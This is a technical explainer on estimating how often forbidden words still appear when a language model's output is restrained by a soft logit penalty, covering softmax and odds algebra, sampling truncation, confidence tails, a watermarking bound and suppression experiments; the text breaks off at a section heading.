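# How often forbidden outputs still appear under a soft logit penalty, and how to estimate the rate

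## Logit penalties, forbidden outputs and leak rates

A logit penalty makes chosen pieces of text less likely each time a language model predicts what comes next. Developers use it to keep unwanted words or names out of generated text. A soft penalty lowers the chance of the unwanted text but leaves it above zero, so developers should expect the text to appear eventually if the model runs long enough. How often it appears depends on the probabilities the model assigns and, just as much, on what the person counting treats as forbidden.

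### From logits to text

A language model works in tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The context is the prompt together with all the text generated so far. From the context the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so a token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ has probability

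*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Suppose the context is "Once upon a" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens: " time" with logit 10, " midnight" with logit 4 and " hill" with logit 3. Softmax gives " time" a probability of 99.7%, " midnight" 0.25% and " hill" 0.09%. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same number to all three logits would not change them.

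The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the context. The model then computes new logits, and the cycle repeats until the text ends. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it, as in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). Within a single response, a word can be almost certain in one context and have negligible probability in the next, and the same fixed penalty applies in both.

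Users can often adjust the probabilities before the draw. Temperature is a number *T* by which the software divides every logit before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between tokens, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. In the example, the probability of " time" falls to about 93% at *T* = 2. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. *Utilities for Generation*, Hugging Face's documentation for the widely used Transformers library, shows two samples from one prompt that differ at temperature 1 and match word for word at 0.0001.

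Temperature also rescales a penalty. If the software subtracts the penalty before dividing by the temperature, a penalty of 10 acts like a penalty of 5 at *T* = 2 and like one of 20 at *T* = 0.5. A leak rate measured at one temperature therefore does not carry over to another. Some providers no longer let users choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature below 1, and the service caps higher values at 1.

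Truncation rules go further and remove unlikely tokens altogether:

- Top-k keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Hugging Face gives 5 to 50 as the usual range.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, usually 0.9 to 0.95.
- Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability, usually 0.01 to 0.2.

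The surviving tokens' probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. By default, vLLM, a program for serving open models to many users, leaves all three rules off. The llama.cpp server, which people often use to run models on their own machines, applies all three by default, with *k* = 40, *p* = 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05, according to the manual that Debian distributes.

Truncation can turn a soft penalty into a ban or cancel it, depending on which is applied first. In the example, a penalty of 10 on " time" lowers its logit from 10 to 0 and its probability from 99.7% to 1.3%, while " midnight" rises to 72% and " hill" to 27%. A top-p rule of 0.95 applied after the penalty keeps " midnight" and " hill" and discards " time", so no leak can occur at this step. If top-p is applied first, it keeps only " time", which has 99.7% of the probability. The penalty then has no effect, and " time" is certain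 to appear because it is the only token left. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* states that the bias is added "prior to sampling", but doesn't specify whether this happens before or after top-p. Estimating a leak rate therefore requires knowing which order the software uses.

### Soft penalties and hard bans

A logit penalty, written *b*, is a fixed positive number that the software subtracts from the logits of the forbidden tokens at every step. This multiplies their odds against all other tokens by *e*⁻ᵇ. A hard ban sets those logits to minus infinity, which softmax converts to a probability of exactly zero. Lee (2025), in *(G)I-DLE*, shows that each allowed token's new probability under a hard ban is its old probability divided by the total probability of all allowed tokens. In the example, a hard ban gives " midnight" 73% and " hill" 27%. The penalty keeps the allowed tokens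 in the same proportion to each other but leaves 1.3% on " time".

As of late 2026 the main interfaces differ in which of these they offer.

| Interface | Soft penalty | Hard ban on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | `logit_bias`, from −100 to 100, on supported models | No separate setting |
| vLLM | `logit_bias` | `bad_words`, `allowed_token_ids` |
| Hugging Face, Transformers | `sequence_bias` | `bad_words_ids`, `suppress_tokens` |
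| llama.cpp server (Debian copy) | `logit_bias` with a number | `logit_bias` with the value `false` |
| Anthropic, OpenAI-compatible layer | Ignored | None listed |

Anthropic's compatibility layer lets developers send requests written for OpenAI's software to Claude models, but it ignores most fields it does not support. A developer who used it to move an application that uses a logit penalty to Claude would lose the penalty and, by Anthropic's account, get no error message. OpenAI also warns that parameter support varies across its own models, particularly the newer reasoning models.

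OpenAI has described its strongest setting, a bias of −100, in three ways. The reference page says that such values "should result in a ban". The June 2026 version of a help article said that −100 blocks a token "in most cases", but by December 2026 the article said that it "strongly discourages" the token. The newest wording is the most careful, since −100 is finite and therefore formally a soft penalty. For the token itself, though, the difference hardly matters. The factor *e*⁻¹⁰⁰ is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so even " time" after "Once upon a" would have a probability near 10⁻⁴¹, too small to turn up in any amount of text that anyone will generate. The exception is a step at which no unpenalized token remains. Smaller penalties leave much more probability, and at *b* = 10 the factor is about one in 22,000. Even with a very large *b*, the word can still appear in a different spelling or as a different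 series of tokens, as the December article notes.

### Tokens, strings and meanings

Forbidding an output can mean forbidding a token, a string or a meaning, so the same text can be a leak under one definition but not under another.

A forbidden token is a single vocabulary entry, a forbidden string is a sequence of characters produced by any tokens, and a forbidden meaning is content expressed in any words. An example in OpenAI's help article, about a cooking assistant that should not mention a pot, shows the difference between a string and a meaning. With a bias of −100 on the tokens for "pot", the assistant might still suggest a "saucepan", which is acceptable if the aim was only to avoid the word but not if the user has no cookware.

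Logit penalties act on tokens only. The gap between token and string is easy to see with the word "time":

- **Leading space.** Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, commonly attach a space to the word that follows it. In the June version of its article, OpenAI gave the number 2435 for "time" and 640 for " time". In the middle of a sentence the model normally uses the version with the space, so a penalty on 2435 alone would miss most occurrences.
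- **Capitalization.** "Time" and "TIME" correspond to other tokens, or to series of tokens, and a penalty on the lowercase entries leaves their logits untouched.
- **Other splits.** The letters can arrive in pieces, as "t" and "ime", "ti" and "me", or one at a time. A four-letter word has three places where a cut could fall and so eight possible splits, of which the single token "time" is one. Not every piece need exist in the vocabulary, but single letters generally do, and so at least one spelling usually stays open.

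The last of these is hard to block by penalizing tokens, because a penalty on "t" or "me" would also affect every other word that uses them, a side effect OpenAI warns about. Models normally give unusual splits very little probability because their training text mostly contains the standard one. A penalty on the standard token makes the unusual splits relatively more likely, and only experiments can determine how often models then use them.

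Hugging Face documents the leading-space problem with a small Qwen model and the prompt "The full name of Donald is Donald". Without any bias, the model continues with "John Trump Sr." A bias of −10 on the token "Trump" has no effect, but the same bias on " Trump", with the leading space, changes the continuation to "John Harper". The first penalty failed because it was applied to the wrong token, not because it was too small. The example uses a single prompt and greedy decoding, so it can't be used to estimate a leak rate.

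Some software accepts whole words or phrases, but the benefit is limited. When a listed phrase takes up several tokens, vLLM's `bad_words` setting blocks only the last token, and only when that token would complete the phrase. The model can still write the beginning and continue in some other way, or spell the same phrase with a different series of tokens. The llama.cpp server instead lowers the logits of every token in a given string, wherever those tokens occur. A penalty on "Hello, World!" would therefore make greetings less likely, but probably commas too.

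The definition of a forbidden output also determines how to check for leaks. A record of token IDs is enough to find forbidden tokens, and a text search finds forbidden strings if it covers the variants of interest. For forbidden meanings, a person or another model has to judge each response, and their mistakes affect the count. Liu and colleagues study meanings, but without a logit penalty. A separate evaluator scores each complete response, and the rare event is a score at or above a chosen threshold.

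### Leak rates and the effect of scale

A leak occurs when a forbidden output appears in text generated under the penalty. A leak rate has to be stated per some unit, and the choice of unit can change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

At a single step, the forbidden mass *m* is the total probability of the forbidden tokens before the penalty, and the residual probability *r* is their total probability after the penalty and any temperature and truncation. In the example, *m* is 0.997 and *r* is 0.013. The **per-step leak rate** is the average of *r* over the steps in text generated by the penalized model. Averaging *r* over ordinary human writing or the unpenalized model's output gives a different quantity, because the penalty changes the text and therefore the context for later steps.

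The **per-sequence leak rate**, *q*, is the probability that one whole generation contains at least one leak. If *r* were the same at each of *L* steps, it would be

*q* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴸ,

which is close to *L* × *r* when that product is small. With *r* at one in a million and 500 tokens per response, about one response in 2,000 would contain a leak. Real values of *r* vary greatly from step to step, and then this formula no longer holds exactly.

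The **expected number of leaks** across *N* generations equals *N* times the average length in tokens times the per-step leak rate, however unevenly the leaks are distributed. The expected number of generations with a leak is *N* × *q*, which can be much smaller because leaks cluster. Once a forbidden word appears, it becomes part of the context and may be more likely to recur. If one response in a million leaks and repeats the forbidden word 50 times, *q* is one in a million, but the average number of leaks per response is 50 in a million.

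The per-step rate is hard to apply to strings and meanings, since a string may span several tokens and a meaning does not appear at a definite step. One can count a string at the token that completes it. The per-sequence rate needs no such convention and applies to all three definitions, so it is more useful for comparisons.

Even a very low leak rate can produce many leaks at a large service. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI economic analysis that put ChatGPT's traffic at over 2.5 billion messages a day, and present traffic may well be higher. If every message gets one response and the per-response rate *q* is one in a million, about 2,500 responses a day contain the forbidden output, or one every 35 seconds. At the same rate, a company that generates 10,000 responses a day would wait 100 days on average for its first leak. If one in a million were instead the per-step rate, and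 responses averaged 500 tokens, the large service would produce about 1.25 million leaks a day. These calculations only illustrate scale and do not assume that ChatGPT applies a logit penalty.

Evidence on leak rates comes from theory, controlled experiments, direct counts, calculations from the model's probabilities, rare-event sampling, extrapolation and reports from deployed systems. Most studies of rare outputs did not use logit penalties, so their methods apply to penalized models more readily than the rates they report.

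## Theory: what a fixed penalty leaves at each step

The residual probability at a single step depends on the penalty *b* and the forbidden mass *m*. A penalty of 10 can make a word 22,000 times less likely in one context, but only three times less likely in another where the model is nearly certain of it. How often a forbidden word still appears therefore depends mostly on how often the model is in the second situation.

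### The odds formula

Let *F* be the sum of exp(*z*) over the forbidden tokens and *A* the same sum over all other tokens, so that the forbidden mass is *m* = *F* / (*F* + *A*). Subtracting *b* from every forbidden logit multiplies *F* by *e*⁻ᵇ and leaves *A* unchanged. The residual probability is then *F*·*e*⁻ᵇ / (*F*·*e*⁻ᵇ + *A*), and dividing top and bottom by *F* + *A* gives

*r* = *m*·*e*⁻ᵇ / (1 − *m* + *m*·*e*⁻ᵇ).

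The relation is simpler in terms of odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus that probability:

*r* / (1 − *r*) = *e*⁻ᵇ × *m* / (1 − *m*).

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a probability of one half, 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the penalty lowers the log-odds of the forbidden mass by exactly *b* in every context. If a temperature *T* is applied after the penalty, the log-odds fall by *b*/*T* from their unpenalized value at that temperature.

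The same fall in log-odds can mean very different changes in probability:

| Forbidden mass *m* | Log-odds | *r* at *b* = 5 | *r* at *b* = 10 | Reduction at *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −9.2 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 22,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0067 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 11,000-fold |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.0045 | 220-fold |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.985 | 0.31 | 3.2-fold |

In the first row, the allowed tokens hold nearly all the probability before the penalty, and the penalty reduces the forbidden tokens' share by almost the full factor of *e*¹⁰. In the last row, the allowed tokens start with a total probability of only 0.0001. Most of the penalty is needed just to make the two groups equally likely, which happens when *b* equals the log-odds and *r* is one half. Beyond that point, each extra unit of penalty soon divides the residual probability by nearly *e* (about 2.7).

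The formula can also be solved for the penalty needed to reach a target residual probability. To bring that probability down to one in a million, a developer needs a penalty of 4.6 if the forbidden mass is 0.0001, but 23 if it is 0.9999. In *CreditDecoding*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation to find the smallest boost that raises a token to a target probability. Their models are diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right, but the softmax algebra is the same. They also note that the required change is highly sensitive to the token's current probability.

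Dividing a token's probability by the same factor everywhere requires a penalty that varies with the context. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (Fan, Ma and Li, 2026) gives the exact offset for a method that corrects overused tokens. This offset depends on how much probability the uncorrected tokens hold, because they absorb what the corrected ones lose. By the paper's formula, cutting a token's probability 22,000-fold takes a penalty of 10 when the token is rare and 19.2 when its probability is 0.9999.

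### Greedy decoding and truncation

Under sampling, a penalty lowers a token's probability smoothly, but under greedy decoding it has no effect unless it exceeds the token's lead over the next-highest token. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates greedy decoding with three tokens that score 3, 2 and 0. The first token leads by 1, so a penalty of 0.9 on it changes nothing, while a penalty of 1.1 makes greedy decoding choose the second token instead. With sampling at temperature 1, the same two penalties would lower the first token's probability from 71% to 49% and 44%, respectively.

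Under greedy decoding, a forbidden token leaks exactly when its lead over the best allowed token exceeds *b*. A given prompt therefore leaks every time or never, unless rounding errors change the outcome. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same models on three types of graphics processor in the 16-bit format BF16. The gap between the two highest logits typically differed by about 0.06 between processor types. A forbidden token whose lead is within a few hundredths of *b* may therefore leak on one machine and not on another.

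If the software truncates after the penalty, it can remove the forbidden token, as top-p did with " time" in the earlier example. It can also remove every other token, which makes the leak certain. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this second kind. After the model has written a forbidden phrase, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10 to the power −10*s*, where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1, and draws again. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, this is the same as a logit penalty of about 23*s*.

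In the example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and *s* is 0.2, which corresponds to a penalty of 4.6. The numbers are illustrative:

1. Before the penalty, "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", has 0.0005.
2. The penalty cuts 0.99 a hundredfold, to 0.0099. All the other tokens together still have 0.01, so "Tapestry" now has about an even chance.
3. Min-p, set at 0.1, drops every token with less than a tenth of the leading token's probability. "Tapestry" still leads, and "Mural" has only about a twentieth of its probability.
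4. "Tapestry" is the only token left, and the sampler is certain to choose it.

Paech and colleagues want this result, since the user asked about tapestries. For a developer who wants to keep the word out, the hundredfold cut had no effect.

In the same example, min-p keeps only "Tapestry" if the penalty is below about 5.3, so the leak is certain. If the penalty is above about 9.9, min-p removes "Tapestry" and no leak is possible. Both words survive between those values, and the outcome is random. A min-p setting of *f* allows a random choice between two leading tokens only when their logits differ by less than ln(1/*f*) after the penalty. This limit is 2.3 for *f* = 0.1 and 3.0 for the llama.cpp server's default of 0.05.

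Top-p can also leave a forbidden token as the only candidate. If a single forbidden token has a probability of 0.9999 and the penalty is 5, its probability after the penalty is still 0.985, so a top-p rule of 0.95 discards every other token. Top-k removes a forbidden token once *k* allowed tokens outrank it, and can leave it as the only candidate only when *k* is 1. All three rules tend to eliminate the occasional leaks in contexts where the forbidden token was unlikely, but top-p and min-p can also make probable leaks certain.

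### Averaging over contexts

A model writes a forbidden word in many different contexts, and the average forbidden mass across them is a poor guide to the leak rate. Suppose that one step in 100,000 has a forbidden mass of 0.9999, perhaps because the user has asked for the word, and that every other step has a forbidden mass of one in a million. With *b* = 10, the calculation for this two-context example is:

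- **Before the penalty**, the average forbidden mass is 10⁻⁵ × 0.9999 + 10⁻⁶, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.
- **After the penalty**, the average residual probability is 10⁻⁵ × 0.31, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. The other steps add only 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

The per-step leak rate falls by a factor of 3.5. Multiplying the original rate by *e*⁻¹⁰ would have predicted a factor of 22,000.

A million generations of 500 tokens contain 500 million steps, of which 5,000 are the confident kind. The expected number of leaks at different penalties is then:

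| Penalty *b* | Expected leaks per million generations | Prediction from multiplying by *e*⁻ᵇ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| 5 | 4,930 | 37 |
| 10 | 1,560 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 5 nearly eliminates the leaks at ordinary steps, cutting them from about 500 to about 3. Total leaks fall by only about 10%, however, so a developer who tested just those two values might conclude that the penalty was faulty. Leaks at the confident steps hardly fall until *b* approaches those steps' log-odds of 9.2, after which they fall quickly.

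The distribution of the forbidden mass across steps matters more here than its average. If every step had the average forbidden mass of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, a penalty of 10 would leave 0.25 leaks per million generations, matching the simple prediction. The uneven distribution has the same average but produces about 6,000 times as many leaks.

This analysis makes the simplifying assumption that the penalized model encounters the same contexts as the unpenalized one. In practice, if the penalty keeps the model from writing a name where it would naturally appear, the name may have high probability again a few words later, which would raise the number of confident steps. The model may also move on to another subject, which would lower it.

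### How the tail of confident contexts sets the leak rate

Real models have a whole range of confidence levels instead of two. Let *L* be the log-odds of the forbidden mass at a randomly chosen step, and suppose that for large *x* the share of steps with *L* above *x* is roughly

P(*L* > *x*) ≈ *C* · exp(−*λx*).

Here *C* sets how common confident contexts are, and *λ* sets how quickly they become rarer as the confidence rises. The result that follows is a derivation from the odds formula, not a published theorem. Steps fall into two groups:

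- **Steps with *L* above *b*.** The forbidden tokens keep at least half the probability, so these steps contribute roughly their own share, *C* · exp(−*λb*).
- **Steps with *L* below *b*.** The residual probability is close to exp(*L* − *b*), so these steps contribute *e*⁻ᵇ times the average of their odds, exp(*L*).

If *λ* is above 1, very confident contexts are so rare that the average odds settle at a fixed number as *b* rises. The second group then accounts for most of the leaks, and the leak rate falls as *e*⁻ᵇ for large *b*. If *λ* is below 1, the average odds keep growing, because a larger *b* brings more confident steps into the average. The contributions of both groups, and so the leak rate, then fall only as fast as exp(−*λb*). The full calculation for *λ* below 1 gives a leak rate of *C* · exp(−*λb*) · π*λ* / sin(π*λ*), where π*λ* / sin(π*λ*) is 1.57 at *λ* = 0.5.

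Raising the penalty from 10 to 20 would divide the leak rate by about 22,000 if *λ* is well above 1, by about 150 if it is 0.5, and by only 2.7 if it is 0.1.

The tail's slope can vary, and its slope around *b* matters most. In the two-context example, the tail is flat between the two confidence levels and drops to zero at 9.2, so the leaks hardly fall until *b* reaches 9.2 and then fall as *e*⁻ᵇ.

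Theory gives some reason to expect an exponential tail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study how the probability of an unwanted response varies between queries. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to argue that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should be roughly linear in that score. When *p* is near 1, the score nearly equals the log-odds, so this linear relationship corresponds to the same exponential tail in the log-odds. The support is indirect because their work concerns whole queries and unpenalized models.

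### How confident models are at each token

No one appears to have published a measurement of *λ* for a penalized word. Several studies do report how confident models are in their top-ranked token, mostly because researchers wanted to know how easily rounding errors could change which token ranks first.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy at over a million steps as the reasoning model Qwen3-8B solved competition mathematics problems at temperature 1. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. It was below 0.01 at 50.64% of steps and above 0.672 at only 20%. An entropy below 0.01 means the leading token has a probability of at least 0.9987, or log-odds of about 6.6. A penalty of 5 on the leading token would therefore leave it with a probability of at least 84% at half of all steps, and a penalty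 of 10 would leave it with at least 3%. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning text, where the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

Other studies measured the leading token's lead over the runner-up, which is also the penalty needed to change a greedy choice. Cooper and colleagues collected 2.6 million greedy choices by three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and science questions, and found median leads between 4 and 19. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) counted the tokens with logits within 2 of the highest, including the highest itself. At steps where rounding errors did not change the choice, which were nearly all of them, the average count was between 1.30 and 1.61 across five models. The lead therefore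 exceeded 2 in at least 39% of those steps for the model with the highest average, and in at least 70% for the model with the lowest.

Leads were generally lower in a much smaller model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32,640 steps and found a lead of 2 or more at 8,166 of them (25%) and a lead below 1 at just over half. Model size may not be the only reason for the difference, because this model was predicting the next token of existing text, while the other studies looked at text the models generated themselves, much of it mathematics.

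These figures give a rough idea of *λ* for the preferred token. If the share of steps with a lead above *x* is exp(−*λx*), then *λ* is the logarithm of one over that share, divided by *x*:

| Study | Model | Share of steps | Implied *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 51% have log-odds above 6.6 | At most 0.10 |
| Cooper and colleagues | Three models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | 50% have a lead above 4 to 19 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
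| Chu and colleagues | Five models, 1 to 14 billion parameters | At least 39% to 70% have a lead above 2 | At most 0.18 to 0.47 |
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25% have a lead of 2 or more | 0.69 |

All of these values are below 1, and those for the larger models are far below it. Cooper and colleagues' data give a second estimate: near a tie, each additional unit of lead included another 6% to 17% of steps. An exponential distribution with *λ* between 0.06 and 0.17 would have the same density there, and this range agrees fairly well with the estimate from the medians.

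The number of leaks depends strongly on *λ*. Suppose a forbidden name is the model's most likely token at one step in 100,000, and generations are 500 tokens long. With a penalty of 10, a million generations would contain about 1,900 leaks if *λ* were 0.1, about 12 if it were 0.7 and about 0.5 if it were 2.

Applying these estimates to a forbidden word assumes that the model is about as confident when it prefers that word as when it prefers any other. This assumption is clearly wrong for some words. In Wang and colleagues' data, the tokens with the highest average entropy included "however", "because" and "suppose", which usually have good substitutes. Those with the lowest included word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) likewise found that models were more certain of digits, symbols and formatting than of ordinary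 words, and more certain of the later pieces of a word than of its first piece.

So *λ* could well exceed 1 for a stylistic word a writer can always replace, and a moderate penalty would then work about as well as *e*⁻ᵇ suggests. It is probably much lower for names, quotations, code and anything the user has explicitly requested. When a word spans several tokens, a soft penalty should also have more effect on the first token than on later ones. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which can split into "cat" and "atonic". A penalty on "atonic" would act only after the model had generated "cat", while a penalty on "cat" would also make other words containing that token less likely.

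The data for the smallest model also don't cover leads much beyond 2, while the leak rate under a penalty of 10 depends on how the tail behaves around 10. Only Cooper and colleagues' medians extend that far, and only for some models on predictable material. It seems safe to expect *λ* below 1 for words that the context can force, but the estimates are too rough to calculate a leak rate from.

### A theorem from watermarking

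*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound on the effect of a fixed logit shift. The paper uses the shift to give generated text a hidden statistical pattern that a detector can recognize. At each step, the method uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary pseudo-randomly into a "green list", containing a fraction *γ* of all tokens, and a "red list" with the rest, then adds a constant *b* to the logits of the green tokens. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so this is equivalent to a penalty *b* on the red tokens, except that the list of penalized tokens changes at every step.

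The theorem uses a quantity that they call spike entropy. For token probabilities *p*ₖ and a positive constant *z*, it is

*S* = Σₖ *p*ₖ / (1 + *z*·*p*ₖ).

It is close to 1 when the probability is spread over many tokens and falls to 1 / (1 + *z*) when a single token has all of it. Write *α* for *e*ᵇ and set *z* = (1 − *γ*)(*α* − 1) / (1 + (*α* − 1)*γ*). If the average spike entropy over *n* tokens is at least *S**, the expected number of green tokens is at least

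*n* · *S** · *γα* / (1 + (*α* − 1)*γ*).

The bound comes from averaging over the random lists. Token *k* is green with probability *γ*. When it is green, the software draws it with probability *αp*ₖ / (1 + (*α* − 1)*G*), where *G* is the total original probability of the green tokens. Since *k* is on the list, *G* averages at most *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*p*ₖ. Because 1/*x* is convex, the average of the fraction is at least its value at the average *G*. Substituting the upper bound on the average *G* and adding up over all tokens gives the theorem.

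Two extreme cases, both with *γ* = 0.5 and *b* = 2, connect the theorem to the odds formula. If the probability is spread evenly over a large vocabulary, the red list's forbidden mass *m* is about 0.5, and the theorem allows at most 12% red tokens, which matches the odds formula. If a single token has all the probability, the theorem allows 50%, the same as with no penalty. Spike entropy measures where ordinary text falls between these two cases.

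Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested these settings on OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, with about 500 generations of 200 tokens from news-like prompts. The average spike entropy was 0.807, for which the theorem guarantees at least 142.2 green tokens, or at most 57.8 red ones. The actual average was 159.5 green and 40.5 red. If the forbidden mass had been one half at every step, the odds formula would have given only 24 red tokens. The actual number was 70% higher because the model was sometimes confident in a token that happened to be red. This is direct evidence that uneven confidence weakens a penalty, although a random half of the vocabulary is a very different target from one forbidden word.

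That weakness is useful for a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", and that a hard red list would sometimes forbid the second word. They designed the soft version to leave such cases nearly untouched, which makes the watermark weaker in predictable text. About 1.6% of the sampled generations fell short of the detection threshold, all of them in the quarter with the lowest spike entropy. *CATMark* (2025) describes the same difficulty with program code, where the model is often highly confident of the next token.

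The theorem can't give a leak rate for a developer's own list of forbidden words. It averages over random lists, so a token to which the model assigns nearly all the probability is red only some of the time. A fixed list may consist of exactly the tokens that get nearly all the probability in certain contexts. Average entropy is also too coarse a measure for rare leaks. In the two-context example, the confident steps account for almost every leak under a penalty of 10, but they are so rare that they can change the average spike entropy by at most one part in 100,000.

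## Controlled experiments: what gets through penalties and bans

By the odds formula, a fixed penalty should remove nearly all of a forbidden word where the model has good alternatives, and much less where it has none. In a few experiments, researchers applied a known penalty or logit shift and counted the forbidden outputs that remained. In each case, more remained than multiplying the original count by *e*⁻ᵇ would leave, usually far more. The researchers mostly had other aims, such as better prose or shorter reasoning, so their counts need some interpretation before they can be used to estimate leak rates.

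### The Antislop experiments

Paech and colleagues wanted to remove clichés from language models' fiction. They generated 2,000 stories per model from Reddit writing prompts and compared how often words and phrases appeared in the stories and in human writing. Gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. They put the most overused words and phrases into ban lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns.

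The main experiment compared four ways of enforcing these lists on gemma-3-12b, with 1,000 outputs per condition. The backtracking sampler from the "Tapestry" example and ordinary token bans with a bias of −100 act during generation. The other two methods, the standard Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and the team's own variant, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), retrain the model to prefer alternatives. Suppression is the fall in the frequency of banned patterns compared with the untreated model. GPT-5 scored writing quality and gave the untreated model 67.8 out of 100.

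At full strength, the sampler suppressed 100% of the patterns and slightly improved the writing score. FTPO suppressed 83% to 92% and left quality almost unchanged. DPO suppressed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 5 to 13 points. Token bans reduced quality by far the most, to 28 at 8,000 patterns. Long ban lists blocked the first tokens of many harmless words, and the output became repetitive and incoherent, with spelling and grammar errors.

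The sampler's intermediate settings are more informative about soft penalties. At a strength *s* of 0.4, equivalent to a logit penalty of about 9.2, the sampler suppressed about 90% of the patterns in ordinary stories. When Paech and colleagues asked for a 500-word story containing a given banned phrase exactly three times, the sampler let the requested phrases through at the same setting, as they intended.

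Even for ordinary stories, the reduction was far smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction this penalty would give for a rare token. If about a tenth of the patterns survived, the second draw must have returned to the banned pattern roughly one time in ten, averaged over the places where the model had written one. In a single context, a first token with an original probability of about 0.999 would return at that rate. It seems more likely that the pattern almost never came back in many places, while in some others the model had hardly any alternative. Min-p may also have contributed, because the team's published configuration sets it at 0.01, which can turn a probable repeat into a certain one.

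These figures do not carry over directly to a standing penalty such as `logit_bias`, because the sampler acts only after a complete pattern has appeared. For a one-token pattern to leak, the software has to draw it twice, once without the penalty and once with it. The probability of a leak at that step is therefore *m* × *r*, while under a standing penalty it is *r*. With a penalty of 9.2, the two compare as follows:

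| Forbidden mass *m* | Standing penalty | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Backtracking nearly eliminates leaks in contexts where the forbidden word was already unlikely, but gives no extra protection where the model gives it a high probability. It doesn't block other words that begin with the same token, because the sampler doesn't backtrack on them. Backtracking reduced throughput by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

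### Logit shifts and measured suppression

The retraining experiments allow a rough check on the theory because Paech and colleagues reported both how far the logits moved and how much of the unwanted text disappeared. Each FTPO training example is a story that stops where a banned pattern would begin. It comes with a rejected token, such as "Elara", and several chosen alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Training pushes the rejected logit down and the chosen ones up, while other terms in the training objective keep the logits near their original values.

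In one test the team varied these restraints. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported averages.

| Training setting | Average shift, rejected | Average shift, chosen | Patterns suppressed | Reduction if the gap were a penalty on a rare token | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger restraint on chosen and rejected logits | −1.50 | +1.18 | 55.9% | 15-fold | 2.3-fold |
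| Default | −3.93 | +1.23 | 84.5% | 170-fold | 6.5-fold |
| No restraint on chosen and rejected logits | −8.31 | −2.91 | 94.5% | 220-fold | 18-fold |
| No cutoff once the chosen token leads | −7.02 | +1.48 | 98.2% | 4,900-fold | 57-fold |

Suppression rises with the gap but is always much weaker than the gap would imply for a rare token. The default setting opened a gap of 5.16 between chosen and rejected tokens. By the odds formula, a penalty of that size gives a 6.5-fold reduction when the forbidden mass is about 0.97. A mass that high is not unreasonable for clichés, since the method targets tokens that the model strongly prefers. The last row deserves little weight because that model had collapsed into repeating single words. The model in the third row had also lost much of its writing quality.

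This comparison is suggestive at best because it relies on averages. If the gap were 8 in half of all contexts and 2.3 in the other half, it would average about 5.2, but even rare tokens would become only about 20 times less frequent, because nearly all those that still appeared would come from the half with the small gap. The gap also depends on which tokens the rejected ones are compared with. Tokens that were neither chosen nor rejected moved by −0.26 on average, so the rejected tokens fell by only 3.7 relative to them, a 39-fold reduction. In addition, the shifts describe the first token of a pattern, while the suppression rate counts complete patterns. The shortfall fits the theory, but several other causes would produce one of similar size.

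### Penalties on hesitation words

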